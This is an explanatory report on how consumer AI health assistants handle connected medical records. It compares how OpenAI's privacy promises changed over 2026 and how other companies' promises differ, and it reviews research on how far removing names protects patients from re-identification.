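# Can AI Assistants Keep Health Records Separate from Advertising and Model Behavior?

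## What happens to a health record once it is connected to an AI assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's consumer products receive over 50 million health questions a day. Before 2026, most users who wanted help with a blood test had to type in the numbers or upload a file. That year, the large AI companies began offering to fetch records directly from hospitals, clinics, phones and watches.

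Those companies could also use the data for other purposes. Several of them sell advertising, and a diagnosis is valuable to advertisers. They also train their models, and real conversations are good training material. They therefore promise, in wording that varies by company, to ring-fence health data. A ring-fence is a rule, contract or technical barrier meant to stop data collected for one purpose from being used for another. How well it works depends partly on how many places the data passes through before the assistant answers.

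### The products

By late 2026 six large technology companies offered a consumer assistant that accepts health records:

- OpenAI: Health in ChatGPT takes records from US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health, plus phone data, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*.
- Microsoft: Copilot Health, a preview for US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365, connects to health records and wearables, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*.
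- Amazon: the Health AI assistant in the One Medical app answers from members' own medical records, according to Amazon, which owns One Medical.
- Anthropic: paying US subscribers can link Claude to lab results, health records and phone health data, according to Anthropic.
- Google: Health Coach, inside the Google Health app, uses data from Fitbit and other devices and any medical records the user has synced, according to Google.
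- Meta: Muse, an agent that can also act on the web for its user, has accepted US medical records since September 2026, according to HealthEx (2026), the company that supplies the connection.

### From the clinic to the reply

Dana, a fictional user, has a blood test on file at her clinic showing an A1c of 7.1 percent. A1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, and 6.5 percent is the usual threshold for diabetes. She has a prescription for metformin, a common first drug for type 2 diabetes, and wears a smartwatch that logs her heart rate, sleep and steps. She connects all of this data to an AI assistant, and one evening she asks it for restaurant suggestions.

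A health record starts in a patient portal, the website where a clinic posts a patient's results and notes. Most of the assistants get records through a connecting company, which gathers them from many providers with the patient's permission and passes them to apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) names b.well as OpenAI's partner for the January launch, and Google also gets its records from b.well, according to Medicare.gov's listing for *Google Health*. HealthEx, whose network includes more than 50,000 US provider organizations, fills the same role for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta's Muse.

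Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* describes the steps Dana would take to connect her records. She would give a phone number, an email address, a selfie and photographs of her government ID to CLEAR, an identity-checking company. She would then authorize HealthEx to collect her records, and Claude to connect to them, for up to a year. HealthEx would look for her providers, and she would log in to each provider's portal. At clinics that use Epic, a widely used records system, every category of data is selected by default, so she would have to untick anything she wanted to hold back. HealthEx would then take 10 to 30 minutes to retrieve the records and prepare them for Claude.

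The watch data reaches the assistant more directly. Apple Health and Android's Health Connect collect readings from watches and fitness apps on the phone, and Dana chooses which categories the assistant may read. A user who connects a fitness app to Meta's AI glasses gives Meta the last 30 days of data, and one consent covers Meta AI on WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, according to Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses*.

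Companies differ in what they then store. OpenAI syncs a copy to its own systems and deletes it within 30 days after the user disconnects the source. Microsoft's Copilot Health reads connected records and wearable data during a conversation, or when it generates the "insights" on the user's home page, but does not store them. Microsoft stores the conversations, by default for 18 months, along with a Health Profile, a short summary of details the user has asked it to save, such as age, health history and goals. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes giving each user a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a separate computer in the cloud, that holds both the agent and the data from connected services. These accounts all come from the companies, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

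Whether or not it is stored, the record has to become text before a language model can use it. Anthropic's *HealthEx*, the directory entry for the connector, lists nine tools that do this, with names like "get_lab_results", "get_medications" and "search_health_data". When Claude calls one, the result comes back as text and is added to the user's question, the earlier messages and any saved notes. The model computes its reply from all of this text, one piece of a word at a time, and any part of the text can affect any later word. Dana's A1c result is now in the same text as her question about dinner. Anthropic limits the exposure by having Claude retrieve only the data a question needs, but a diabetes drug is arguably relevant to a question about food.

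In January OpenAI tried to prevent this kind of mixing by making Health a separate space with its own chats, files and memories, none of which carried over into ordinary conversations. It dropped that design in July, after finding that more than 70 percent of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside the space. OpenAI concluded that health questions come up in the middle of other things. ChatGPT can now draw on connected data in any chat. OpenAI's example is a restaurant suggestion that takes a dietary restriction into account. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before each use unless the user chose otherwise. The default is now "Allow low-risk actions", which is looser than "Always ask" or "Allow read actions". Microsoft still keeps Copilot Health separate from the rest of Copilot.

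The assistant recommends a grill and a Mediterranean restaurant to Dana and leaves out the pasta bar around the corner, without mentioning diabetes. Her question and the answer go into her chat history. If she disconnects her clinic next month, OpenAI will delete the synced record, but whatever ChatGPT wrote from it will stay in her history until she deletes those conversations. Microsoft likewise warns that Copilot Health keeps access to what the user discussed in past chats.

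The last stop is memory, the notes about a user that an assistant saves and brings into later conversations. OpenAI does not create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations that use those records when memory is on. Dana's A1c figure would not become a memory, but a remark she made while discussing it might, such as that she is trying to eat fewer carbohydrates. Anthropic says it designed Claude's memory not to use sensitive health data in future conversations, while still keeping the user's "areas of concern" in mind. The two are hard to separate, because a concern about blood sugar is itself fairly sensitive.

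### Why HIPAA usually stays behind

In the United States, medical privacy law mostly does not travel with a health record, though many patients assume it does. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) regulates providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It limits what Dana's clinic may do with her test result. When she directs a copy to a consumer app, the app's maker is working for her, not the clinic, so HIPAA normally does not cover it. The clinic's copy stays protected, while the app's copy falls under the company's own policies and whatever other federal and state rules apply. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made this point to Axios for *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, adding that each company is then left to set its own rules. Microsoft tells users that HIPAA does not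 apply to most direct-to-consumer wellness products. OpenAI does not offer a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that binds a provider's contractor to HIPAA's duties, for Health in ChatGPT.

However, *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) found that two of the five products it compared, Amazon's One Medical assistant and Verily Me from Google's sister company Verily, are marketed as HIPAA-compliant. Both services include licensed clinicians, which brings them closer to ordinary medical care. The difference between these products and other chatbots also matters outside advertising. Axios noted that litigants or government agencies could subpoena health information from a chatbot company, and that news organizations suing OpenAI over copyright had already obtained millions of ChatGPT logs.

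### What counts as health data, and what counts as using it

Dana's restaurant list contains no medical fact, yet it would probably have looked different if her blood sugar had been normal. That is what influence means: health data influences an output if the output would have been different had the health data been different. To test for it, one would keep her question, her location and everything else unrelated to her health the same, swap in a record with a normal A1c and no metformin, and compare the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of answers proves little, and the comparison has to be between probabilities. Write H for the health data, X for everything unrelated to it and Y for the output. Then H influences Y if, for some alternative health data H′,

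P(Y | X, H) ≠ P(Y | X, H′),

where P(Y | X, H) is the probability of output Y when the system runs on X and H.

The swap has to include everything derived from the record. Suppose the assistant saved a note last month that Dana prefers low-carbohydrate food, after a conversation about her lab results. A tester who replaced the record today but left the note might see the same restaurants and wrongly conclude that her health data played no part.

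For that reason, two kinds of data need separate names. Connected records are the medical records and wearable or app data that Dana links to the assistant. Derived data is anything produced from them, such as the restaurant reply, a summary of her lab trends, the note about carbohydrates, or a guess that she might buy a glucose monitor. A promise can cover connected records but leave out derived data. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, the company does not use synced data to train its foundation models or target ads, but depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to the data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* defines consumer health data more broadly, to include other information that someone could use to infer health data.

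Some sensitive facts are typed into the chat rather than connected or derived. If Dana types that she has diabetes, a promise about connected data may not cover that statement, because it didn't come from a portal or a watch.

Dana connected her records so that they would change the answers she gets. The ring-fence has to let her health data shape those answers while keeping it out of advertising and out of the training of models that other people use. It could fail in five ways.

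The simplest way for health information to leak is for the record itself to get out. An employee, a contractor or a badly configured system could pass Dana's A1c result to the part of the company that selects ads. The companies' promises address this route most directly, and it is the easiest to write a rule for, because the record has a known location and format. Assistants that act for their users complicate this a little. ChatGPT can use other connected services on Dana's behalf, and OpenAI describes extra checks for actions that might disclose health information, such as sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data.

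A company could instead use copies of the records with the names removed. Google asks users of its Health Coach whether they want to take part in research. If Dana agreed, Google could remove her name, email address and other direct identifiers, then train the coach's model on her interactions and use her data to develop new products, including products for businesses. The date of her blood test, her prescription and months of heart-rate readings could remain, so her privacy would depend on whether someone could still identify her from that combination.

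Even if she never connects the clinic, a company that has only the sleep, step and heart rate data from her watch might try to predict her diagnosis. Predicting an undisclosed fact about a person from other data is called attribute inference. The result would be a probability rather than a lab value, but that may be enough for an advertiser.

The restaurant conversation could also inform advertising even if the health record is never shared. Dana's chat is now about places with low-sugar menus, and her saved notes mention carbohydrates. If the company chose ads based on either the current chat or what the assistant remembers about her, its ad system would have a good clue to her condition without seeing a medical record. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* quoted a warning, as OpenAI was moving to explore advertising, that the separation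 between health data and the memories ChatGPT takes from other conversations had to be "airtight". Meta states that Muse does not share conversations, or the data in a user's virtual machine, with its ad systems, which would prevent this kind of targeting within Meta. But Muse can also fill in forms and buy things on the open web, and a shop that receives an order for glucose test strips learns something about the buyer whatever Meta does.

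The last route is model training, which uses data to adjust a model's internal parameters and so affects its behavior for every user. Under OpenAI's November terms, Dana's conversation about her blood test could be used for training if her settings allow it. The conversation's effect on any one answer would be tiny, but it would extend to other users, and disconnecting her clinic would not undo it.

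## What exactly do the companies promise, and how have the promises changed?

OpenAI rewrote its promises about health data twice in 2026, and each version protected less than the one before. The change is easy to miss because OpenAI has promised throughout not to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, on the records that people connect. The rewrites reduced the protection for everything around the record, such as conversations about it and the memories created from them.

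### January: everything inside the space

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, it promised that health information and memories would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. Chats outside Health could not access the files, conversations or memories inside it. ChatGPT could still use an ordinary chat, such as one about a recent move, to make a health conversation more relevant. When someone raised a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving into Health for the extra protection.

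The launch post ruled out training on Health conversations but did not mention advertising. OpenAI's help article *What is ChatGPT Health?* ruled out using Health conversations, memory or files for ads, as well as showing ads in Health. ChatGPT had no ads when Health launched. OpenAI began testing them in the US on February 9, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*.

The January terms had some weaknesses. In most of the help article, OpenAI stated without qualification that it did not train on Health information, but in the answer about HIPAA it wrote that it did not do so "by default", which usually implies a setting someone can change. Outside apps, including Peloton, Instacart and Weight Watchers, were off in the Health space until the user enabled them. An enabled app could receive relevant parts of a Health conversation and, if memory was on, relevant memories.

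Still, the basic rule was that OpenAI's promise covered everything in the Health space, however it got there. If Dana had typed into Health that she has diabetes, without connecting anything, the promise would have covered that sentence as fully as her lab result. She could tell whether the promise applied by checking which part of ChatGPT she was in.

### July: conversations that use the data

On July 23 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on connected data in any chat, so the company switched from basing the protection on where a conversation took place to basing it on the data used. It promised not to use connected medical records and Apple Health information, "and conversations that use it", to train its foundation models or target ads, regardless of the user's model-training setting.

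This was in one way the best wording of the three. It covered training and ads in the same sentence, and no setting could undo it. It also covered some derived data. If ChatGPT consulted Dana's record before suggesting the grill, the promise applied to the whole restaurant conversation, even though neither she nor ChatGPT had mentioned diabetes.

The July promise did not cover health information typed into a chat that used no connected data. The user's ordinary training setting applied to those chats, so if Dana described her diabetes in one, she did not have the protection that January's separate space would have given her.

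OpenAI's July promise also left out memories, which in January it had said it would not use for training or ads. The new promise covered only the connected information and the conversations that use it, while OpenAI told users that Health conversations could create memories for future chats. Suppose ChatGPT saves a note that Dana is cutting down on carbohydrates, and three weeks later she asks for a recipe. If ChatGPT uses the note without opening her record, it is unclear whether the recipe chat counts as a conversation that uses connected data. On a literal reading, it does not, so her ordinary settings would apply.

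At first, users could see which conversations the promise covered because ChatGPT asked permission before using their health data. On September 14, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, new Health connections began following the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. If the user has never changed that setting, ChatGPT asks permission only before sensitive actions. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to skip the requests.

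That figure is good evidence that people found the prompts annoying, but weaker evidence that they would accept the change that followed. In September, letting ChatGPT use a record freely had no effect on training or ads, because the July promise excluded those conversations. Two months later, the same permission did affect training or ads.

### November: only the synced data

The current terms date from November 19, when OpenAI updated its Health Privacy Notice. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update accompanied Health's expansion to Android phones, the desktop app and dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working between conversations.

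In its new notice, OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models or target ads using "data synced via Connected Health Accounts", its term for linked providers, Apple Health and Android's Health Connect. But depending on the user's settings, the notice allows OpenAI to improve its models with chats that refer to the synced data and with "content derived from it".

OpenAI changed its help article to match. The article used to state that OpenAI did not use data connected in Health, or conversations that use that data, to train models or target ads. It now states that OpenAI does not use the synced data for either purpose, and that what happens to the rest depends on the user's model-improvement setting.

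The table compares the three versions. The January column combines the launch post with the first help article.

| | January | July 23 | November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected records, for training | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Connected records, for ads | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Conversations using the records, for training | Not used | Not used, whatever the setting | May be used, depending on the setting |
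| Conversations using the records, for ads | Not used | Not used | Not addressed |
| Memories from those conversations, for training | Not used | Not addressed | May be used, depending on the setting |
| Memories from those conversations, for ads | Not used | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The setting lets ChatGPT learn from people's conversations unless they opt out, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. If Dana has never opened her data controls, her conversations about her blood test went from excluded to available for training without her doing anything. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it has begun to use such conversations, or how many it uses.

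Information from synced records can also lose its protection from training when ChatGPT repeats it in a conversation. If Dana asks about her blood test, ChatGPT will very likely repeat the result, 7.1 percent. That reply can be used for training, even though the entry from her clinic cannot. Since September 28, users have also been able to get a written explanation without typing anything, by selecting a chart or lab result in the Health tab, and ChatGPT writes updates automatically when new records arrive. OpenAI does not define "content derived from it", but an automatic explanation of a lab result seems to fit.

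The OpenAI notice also distinguishes data synced from connected accounts, which gets the unconditional promise, from what people provide in conversation, including symptoms, medications and their family's health history, which does not. OpenAI can therefore use what Dana says about her mother's heart disease to improve its models if Dana's setting allows it, and her mother has no say.

In July, a user could let OpenAI train on ordinary chats and still keep health conversations out, because the company's promise at the time overrode the user's training setting. That choice no longer exists. The only opt-out OpenAI now describes is a general switch called "Improve the model for everyone". To keep her blood sugar out of training that way, Dana has to exclude her chats about recipes and holiday plans too.

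The notice also does not distinguish between conversations from before and after November 19. Someone who discussed a biopsy with ChatGPT in August did so under a promise that OpenAI would never train on that conversation, and the new wording contains no exception for it. OpenAI may well exclude the older conversations from training, but it has not committed to that in the notice.

The company's stated reason is "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant", and there is a reasonable case for this. In July OpenAI described working with hundreds of physicians to write realistic health scenarios for testing its models. Conversations based on real records would include incomplete medication lists, conflicting results and badly phrased questions that physicians might not think of. Better answers would benefit the people who supplied the data. But this is at least as good a reason to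 ask users for their health conversations as to take them by default.

That one clause appears to be OpenAI's only public explanation. In the notice, OpenAI says it may email or notify users about material changes, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The change received little press coverage; Faisal gave it half a sentence near the end of an article about fitness trackers. The day after the January launch, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, had warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and so could change its terms at any time. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) reproduces her comment. Whether the law leaves companies that free is disputed, but OpenAI did change its wording within the year.

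### What the November notice leaves open about ads

In July OpenAI promised not to target ads using conversations that draw on connected data. In November it made that promise only for the synced data, which is the important change for advertising. It did not claim a right to use the conversations for ads, since the sentence about them concerns model improvement. The notice supplements OpenAI's general privacy policy, so readers have to check the company's general rules on ads.

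Those rules matter mainly for people who pay little or nothing, because Health is open to users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, but ads appear only on Free and Go. According to the October version of its ads page, OpenAI chooses ads partly from the current conversation. If the user has ad personalization on, its system can also consider past chats, memory and "personalized model responses" in the current thread. A restaurant list that ChatGPT adjusted to Dana's blood sugar is a personalized response in the ordinary sense of the term.

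The ads page makes no exception for conversations that use connected health data. In October it didn't need one, because the July promise already covered those conversations. Once OpenAI removed conversations from the promise, nothing in the health notice or the ad rules clearly kept them out of ad selection. OpenAI may still exclude them and have worded the new sentence carelessly, or it may have wanted the option of using them. The published texts fit either explanation, and OpenAI could settle the matter by adding one clause.

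OpenAI makes much firmer promises about what advertisers receive. It says they get totals such as views and clicks, and never chats, memories, names or sensitive information such as health. A user who messages an advertiser through an ad reveals only those messages. This protects Dana from the glucose-monitor company, but her question is about OpenAI. Under a heading about which signals the ad system does not use, OpenAI lists only what advertisers never see. The system could still use a signal to pick an ad without passing it to anyone.

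The remaining protection limits where ads appear. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, the day after the health notice, rules out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. OpenAI's systems decide whether a conversation qualifies by considering its subject, whether that subject is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Ads may still appear if a condition is mentioned only in passing.

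Dana's conversation about her blood test should therefore carry no ads. Her restaurant question probably can, even if she mentions carbohydrates. The placement rule covers where an ad may appear but not which earlier conversations may be used to choose it, so an ad could comply with the rule and still be chosen partly because of the blood test conversation.

The policies also limit which products companies can advertise. OpenAI bans ads for diet pills, detox programs and health coaching, and restricts most medical advertising. But it may approve US advertisers case by case in several health categories, including medical tests, consumer medical devices and wearables, dietary supplements, health insurance, hospitals and disease awareness campaigns. Companies selling general nutrition products or fitness equipment may advertise if they make no medical claims. A sign that someone has diabetes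 would be commercially valuable to quite a few of these businesses.

OpenAI reviews most ads with automated systems under human oversight, and it concedes that no review system is perfect. This is normal for an ad business, but it is weaker than January's promise of no ads in Health, which users could check by looking at the screen. Now a user who sees an ad beside a conversation has to guess how OpenAI's systems classified it.

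### Getting January's protection back

A user can restore much of the old arrangement through settings. Dana would turn off "Improve the model for everyone", then switch off ad personalization, or at least the option that lets past chats and memory influence her ads. With personalization off, OpenAI still chooses ads based on the current chat. To remove ads, she would have to pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the Free plan and accept fewer messages and tools.

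For memory, OpenAI suggests creating a separate project for health conversations with "project-only memory", which keeps what ChatGPT learns there out of other chats. People who tried Health before July already have something like this. Their old conversations are in a Health Project that keeps the original separation, so OpenAI can evidently still provide it. Dana might also set Health to "Always ask" so that she knows when ChatGPT is using her record.

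Some features protect less than their names suggest. Locked chats, introduced in October, hide a conversation behind a PIN but do not change the model-improvement setting, according to OpenAI. Temporary chats offer more protection because they show no ads and create no memories. By default they cannot use plugins, including Health, but since late August users have been able to turn on personalization when starting a temporary chat. If a user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary conversation and follows the account's settings.

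In January, a user got the protection by opening Health. Now she has to find four or five controls in different menus and understand what each one doesn't cover, though none of this is especially difficult.

### Where other companies draw the line

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI to personalize the ads and content they see on its apps. Someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking may start to see ads for hiking boots. Meta excludes some topics from ad targeting, including health, religion and politics.

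This rule handles one case better than OpenAI's current wording does, because it treats Dana's diabetes as a health topic whether she typed it herself or it came from a clinic. But Meta's systems have to decide whether each conversation is about health. Metformin is clearly a health topic, while a search for low-carbohydrate lunches could just as easily be about food, and if the systems classify it as food, the rule does not apply. The rule also covers only ads and does not limit training.

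Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations away from its ad systems is simpler because it doesn't require classifying conversations by topic. As written, it protects conversations from ad targeting more fully than OpenAI's November notice does, though most people would expect the reverse because Meta depends on advertising.

Microsoft has stayed closest to OpenAI's January design, keeping Copilot Health separate from the rest of Copilot. Because health conversations there happen in their own space, a rule about that space can cover typed statements and replies as well as records. Anthropic relies more on its broad definition of consumer health data, which would include a note about carbohydrates. That definition protects people only as far as the rules that use it do, but it is a better starting point than a category limited to "synced" data.

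Amazon markets its One Medical assistant as HIPAA-compliant, so its promises rest partly on medical privacy law. For Health Coach, Google instead relies on the user's consent to research and on removing names before training. Whether Dana should consent depends on how much the data still reveals about her without her name.

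## Does removing names make health records safe to reuse?

Removing names from a health record protects the patient from only some people. It doesn't hide Dana from the company that makes her assistant, which has to know whose account it is serving. It matters when the company copies her data for another use, such as counting what people ask about, giving a sample of conversations to a contractor, or assembling a training set, as Google does with Health Coach users who agree to take part in research.

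De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record no longer identifies a person. Re-identification means working out whom the record describes anyway. The difficulty depends mostly on what else the holder of the de-identified record knows. A stranger with a table of ages and diagnoses may be unable to identify anyone, but the company that made the table still has the original records.

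### What HIPAA accepts

HIPAA does not apply to most consumer assistants, but its definition of de-identified health data is the usual one in the United States. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) describes Expert Determination, one of two ways a hospital can meet that definition. An expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is minimal, whatever de-identification method the hospital used.

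Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of detail to remove, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers. It reduces dates to the year. It cuts US postal (ZIP) codes to their first three digits, or replaces them with 00000 where the three-digit area has 20,000 people or fewer, according to Sweeney (2013), *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*. The last item is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

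Once a hospital has met either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with the data, including selling it. European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, records that carry a code in place of a name still count as personal data if someone could link them back to the patient.

A Safe Harbor copy of Dana's record would include her sex, her year of birth, part of her ZIP code, a 2026 A1c result of 7.1 percent and a prescription for metformin. A company not covered by HIPAA could leave in the exact date of the test and still call its copy de-identified.

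### How few facts single someone out

The day matters because ordinary facts become rare in combination. Take someone's full birth date and sex. With 365 days, about 80 years of birth and two sexes, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. In a postal area of 10,000 people, a woman is unique if none of the other 9,999 shares her combination, and each of them has a 1 in 58,400 chance of doing so. The probability that she is unique is therefore

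(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ e^(−10,000/58,400) ≈ 0.84,

or about 84 percent.

The formula assumes that people are spread evenly across ages, which they are not, but the size of the area affects the result more. The formula gives 87 percent for an area of 8,000 people and 63 percent for one of 27,000. These happen to match the two best-known estimates for the United States as a whole. In 2000, Sweeney used census figures to estimate that at most 87 percent of Americans had a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The computer scientist Philippe Golle redid the estimate in 2006 and got about 63 percent, which is still a clear majority.

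Safe Harbor deals with this problem well. Year of birth and sex alone give 160 combinations, so even in an area of 20,000 people, Dana would share hers with about 125 others. But her record also contains medical facts. If someone knows three of them, each true of one person in ten and unrelated to the others, the expected number of other people who match drops from 125 to about 0.125, and the chance that she is unique rises to 88 percent. Most three-digit areas hold far more than 20,000 people, but in an area with ten times the population, one more such fact gives the same result.

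A dataset that covers only part of the population, as most do, protects people less than defenders of published data suggest. They argue that an attacker can't be sure of a match because a record that looks unique may have a double among the people left out. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) tested this defense with a statistical model that estimates, from a partial dataset, how likely a match is to be correct. Across 210 populations, the model separated unique people from the rest with scores between 0.84 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Applied to the United States, it implied that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of people correctly. That figure is an estimate, not a count of successful attacks, and an attacker would first have to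 know all 15 attributes.

Someone can also learn Dana's diagnosis without finding her record. Sondeck and Laurent (2025), in *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk*, give the example of a table in which nobody is unique but all the men in their twenties have the same illness. Anyone who knows that a man of that age is in the table knows what he has. If a company shared a de-identified file of users who take metformin, anyone who knew Dana was in it could probably infer her diagnosis without knowing which of the 125 records was hers.

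### Putting names back

To attach a name to a unique record, an attacker needs a second source that has names and some of the same facts. In 1997 Sweeney showed she could find the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, using his birth date, sex and ZIP code from a voter list. Critics later objected that there were few documented and verified cases like this. State health databases had also stopped giving full birth dates, so in 2013 she tried again with data then on sale.

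Washington State sold a file of its 648,384 hospital stays in 2011 for $50. The file had no names, but it gave each patient's age in months, sex, ZIP code, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney collected local news stories about 81 people taken to hospital that year, most of them after car crashes or assaults, and looked up their birth dates and ZIP codes in public records. For 35 of them, exactly one hospital record matched. A reporter reached eight of the 35, and all eight confirmed the match. Sweeney then gave five unsolved cases to a temporary worker with no technical training, who solved all five.

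Ten of the 35 records included details that could embarrass or harm the patient, such as venereal disease or drug dependency. Sweeney pointed out that an employer or bank often knows as much about a hospital stay as a newspaper does.

The Washington file included more detail than HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard allows, because HIPAA does not apply to data that states collect under their own laws. Many of the matches would probably have failed if the file had given only years and shortened ZIP codes. The study is therefore better evidence about files that drop names but keep dates than about files that meet Safe Harbor.

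Australia's health department took more care. In August 2016 it published up to 30 years of medical and prescription bills for 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. It encrypted the patients' ID numbers, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague decrypted the doctors' ID numbers, and the department then took the file down. In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), they showed that they could also identify patients without decrypting anything.

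Vanessa Teague first searched the file for herself. It contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her, of whom 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None of the 23 had children with the same birthdays as hers, so she wasn't in the file, but if she had been, these details would have identified her. The team then searched for public figures, using news reports of births, operations and football injuries. Their 43 searches produced seven unique matches, of which they judged three or four likely to be right. They also rejected a promising match for a politician who had had tuberculosis, because national billing totals showed four tuberculosis tests, rather than one, for people of his age in his state at the time.

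Shifting the dates further helped less than one might expect. With dates shifted by up to two weeks, more than 55,000 mothers in the file had a unique combination of birth year and delivery dates. Doubling the shift to 28 days left 30,000 unique. A 90-day shift still left more than 9,000 and would make the dates useless for much research on pregnancy.

The team's most relevant example for an AI company is a health insurer, which already has its customers' names. An insurer could add up a year's payments for each customer's care and search the public file for the same total. In 2014, the government's payments alone gave a unique total for nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with bills. The insurer could even match the records using a nameless copy of its own database and restore the names afterwards.

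Similarly, if the maker of Dana's assistant removes her name from a copy of a conversation but keeps her wording, it can find her account by searching its own logs for one distinctive sentence. Removing her name does not prevent this, so the maker would need a rule or a technical barrier against such searches.

Australia's privacy regulator held that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", according to the team's follow-up, *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019). The attorney general tried and failed to make re-identifying such data a crime.

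### The case for de-identification

The Washington and Australian files both gave dates in more detail than Safe Harbor allows. The main argument for de-identification is that the famous attacks succeeded on data that nobody had de-identified properly. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) tested this argument. According to a later review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, it found only six published attacks on health data, mostly by researchers who wanted to show that re-identification was possible. Only one of the six targeted data that met a recognized standard. That attack, a test that the US government commissioned on HIPAA-compliant records, had a success rate of 0.00013, or about 13 patients in 100,000.

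That number is reassuring and is consistent with the calculation above, in which Safe Harbor leaves Dana in a group of at least 125 people of her age and sex. Hallaj and colleagues also consider re-identification by outsiders unlikely, but they warn that AI can identify individuals from their heart and movement signals, which Safe Harbor does not specifically list.

The reviewers have an interest in the answer. In a *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that all four of them consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded a company called Privacy Analytics. That interest does not make their count wrong, and academics who publish attacks also benefit when the attacks work. The more serious weakness is that the low rate rests on a single test, done before today's language models existed. The review could also count only published attacks. A data broker who matched records for profit would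 keep quiet, and as Sweeney noted, a patient who lost a job or a loan as a result could not trace the cause.

Restricting access to health records may protect patients more than further editing the records. The later review found no published method of re-identifying patients when researchers work inside a secure system that prevents them from bringing in other data. For a contractor handling conversations, that would mean reading them on the company's machines and taking no copies.

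### What language models change

People talk to assistants in free text, which none of the six attacks involved. Dana's conversations could mention her job, her daughter's school and the clinic she dislikes, and a company couldn't remove those details by deleting a labeled column.

Software has to find identifying details before it can remove them, and its success varies widely. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one collection of medical notes and found only 39 percent of the names in nursing notes from another source, where simple dictionary tools found 97 percent. Chats with an assistant are even less like the notes that most of these tools are trained on. Details other than names can also identify a patient. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of a rare diagnosis, a named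 specialist center and a treatment date, which together can identify a child with cancer. The paper argues that Safe Harbor's catch-all already covers such details, so a hospital that removes only the other listed items has not fully complied.

Several teams have tried to identify patients from what de-identification software leaves in their records. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a language model to match notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to a database of several thousand patients. After the best of three de-identification tools had masked everything it recognized as identifying, the model still matched 9 percent of the notes to the right person. The matching was easier because the team picked notes rich in personal details and trained the model on other notes from the same hospital, paired with the right patients.

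In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in a larger, more typical collection of notes. They ran a standard de-identification tool on 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, another New York hospital, and trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, neighborhood, insurance type and whether the area was rich or poor, plus the month and year of the note. They then picked a patient at random from those who matched the guesses. In the best setup, the chance of picking the right patient was 0.34 percent, about 37 times the chance from always guessing the most common answers.

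The real risk could be lower or higher than 0.34 percent. That figure is for an attacker who has the hospital's complete patient list, which a stranger would not have. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a real attacker would check the shortlist against social media instead of drawing a name at random.

In the same experiment, the model could guess a patient's neighborhood somewhat better than chance from the diagnosis alone, because illness varies with income, age and place. Better editing can't solve the whole problem, because a company could remove that clue only by removing the diagnosis, and then the record would be of little use for medical research or for training a health assistant.

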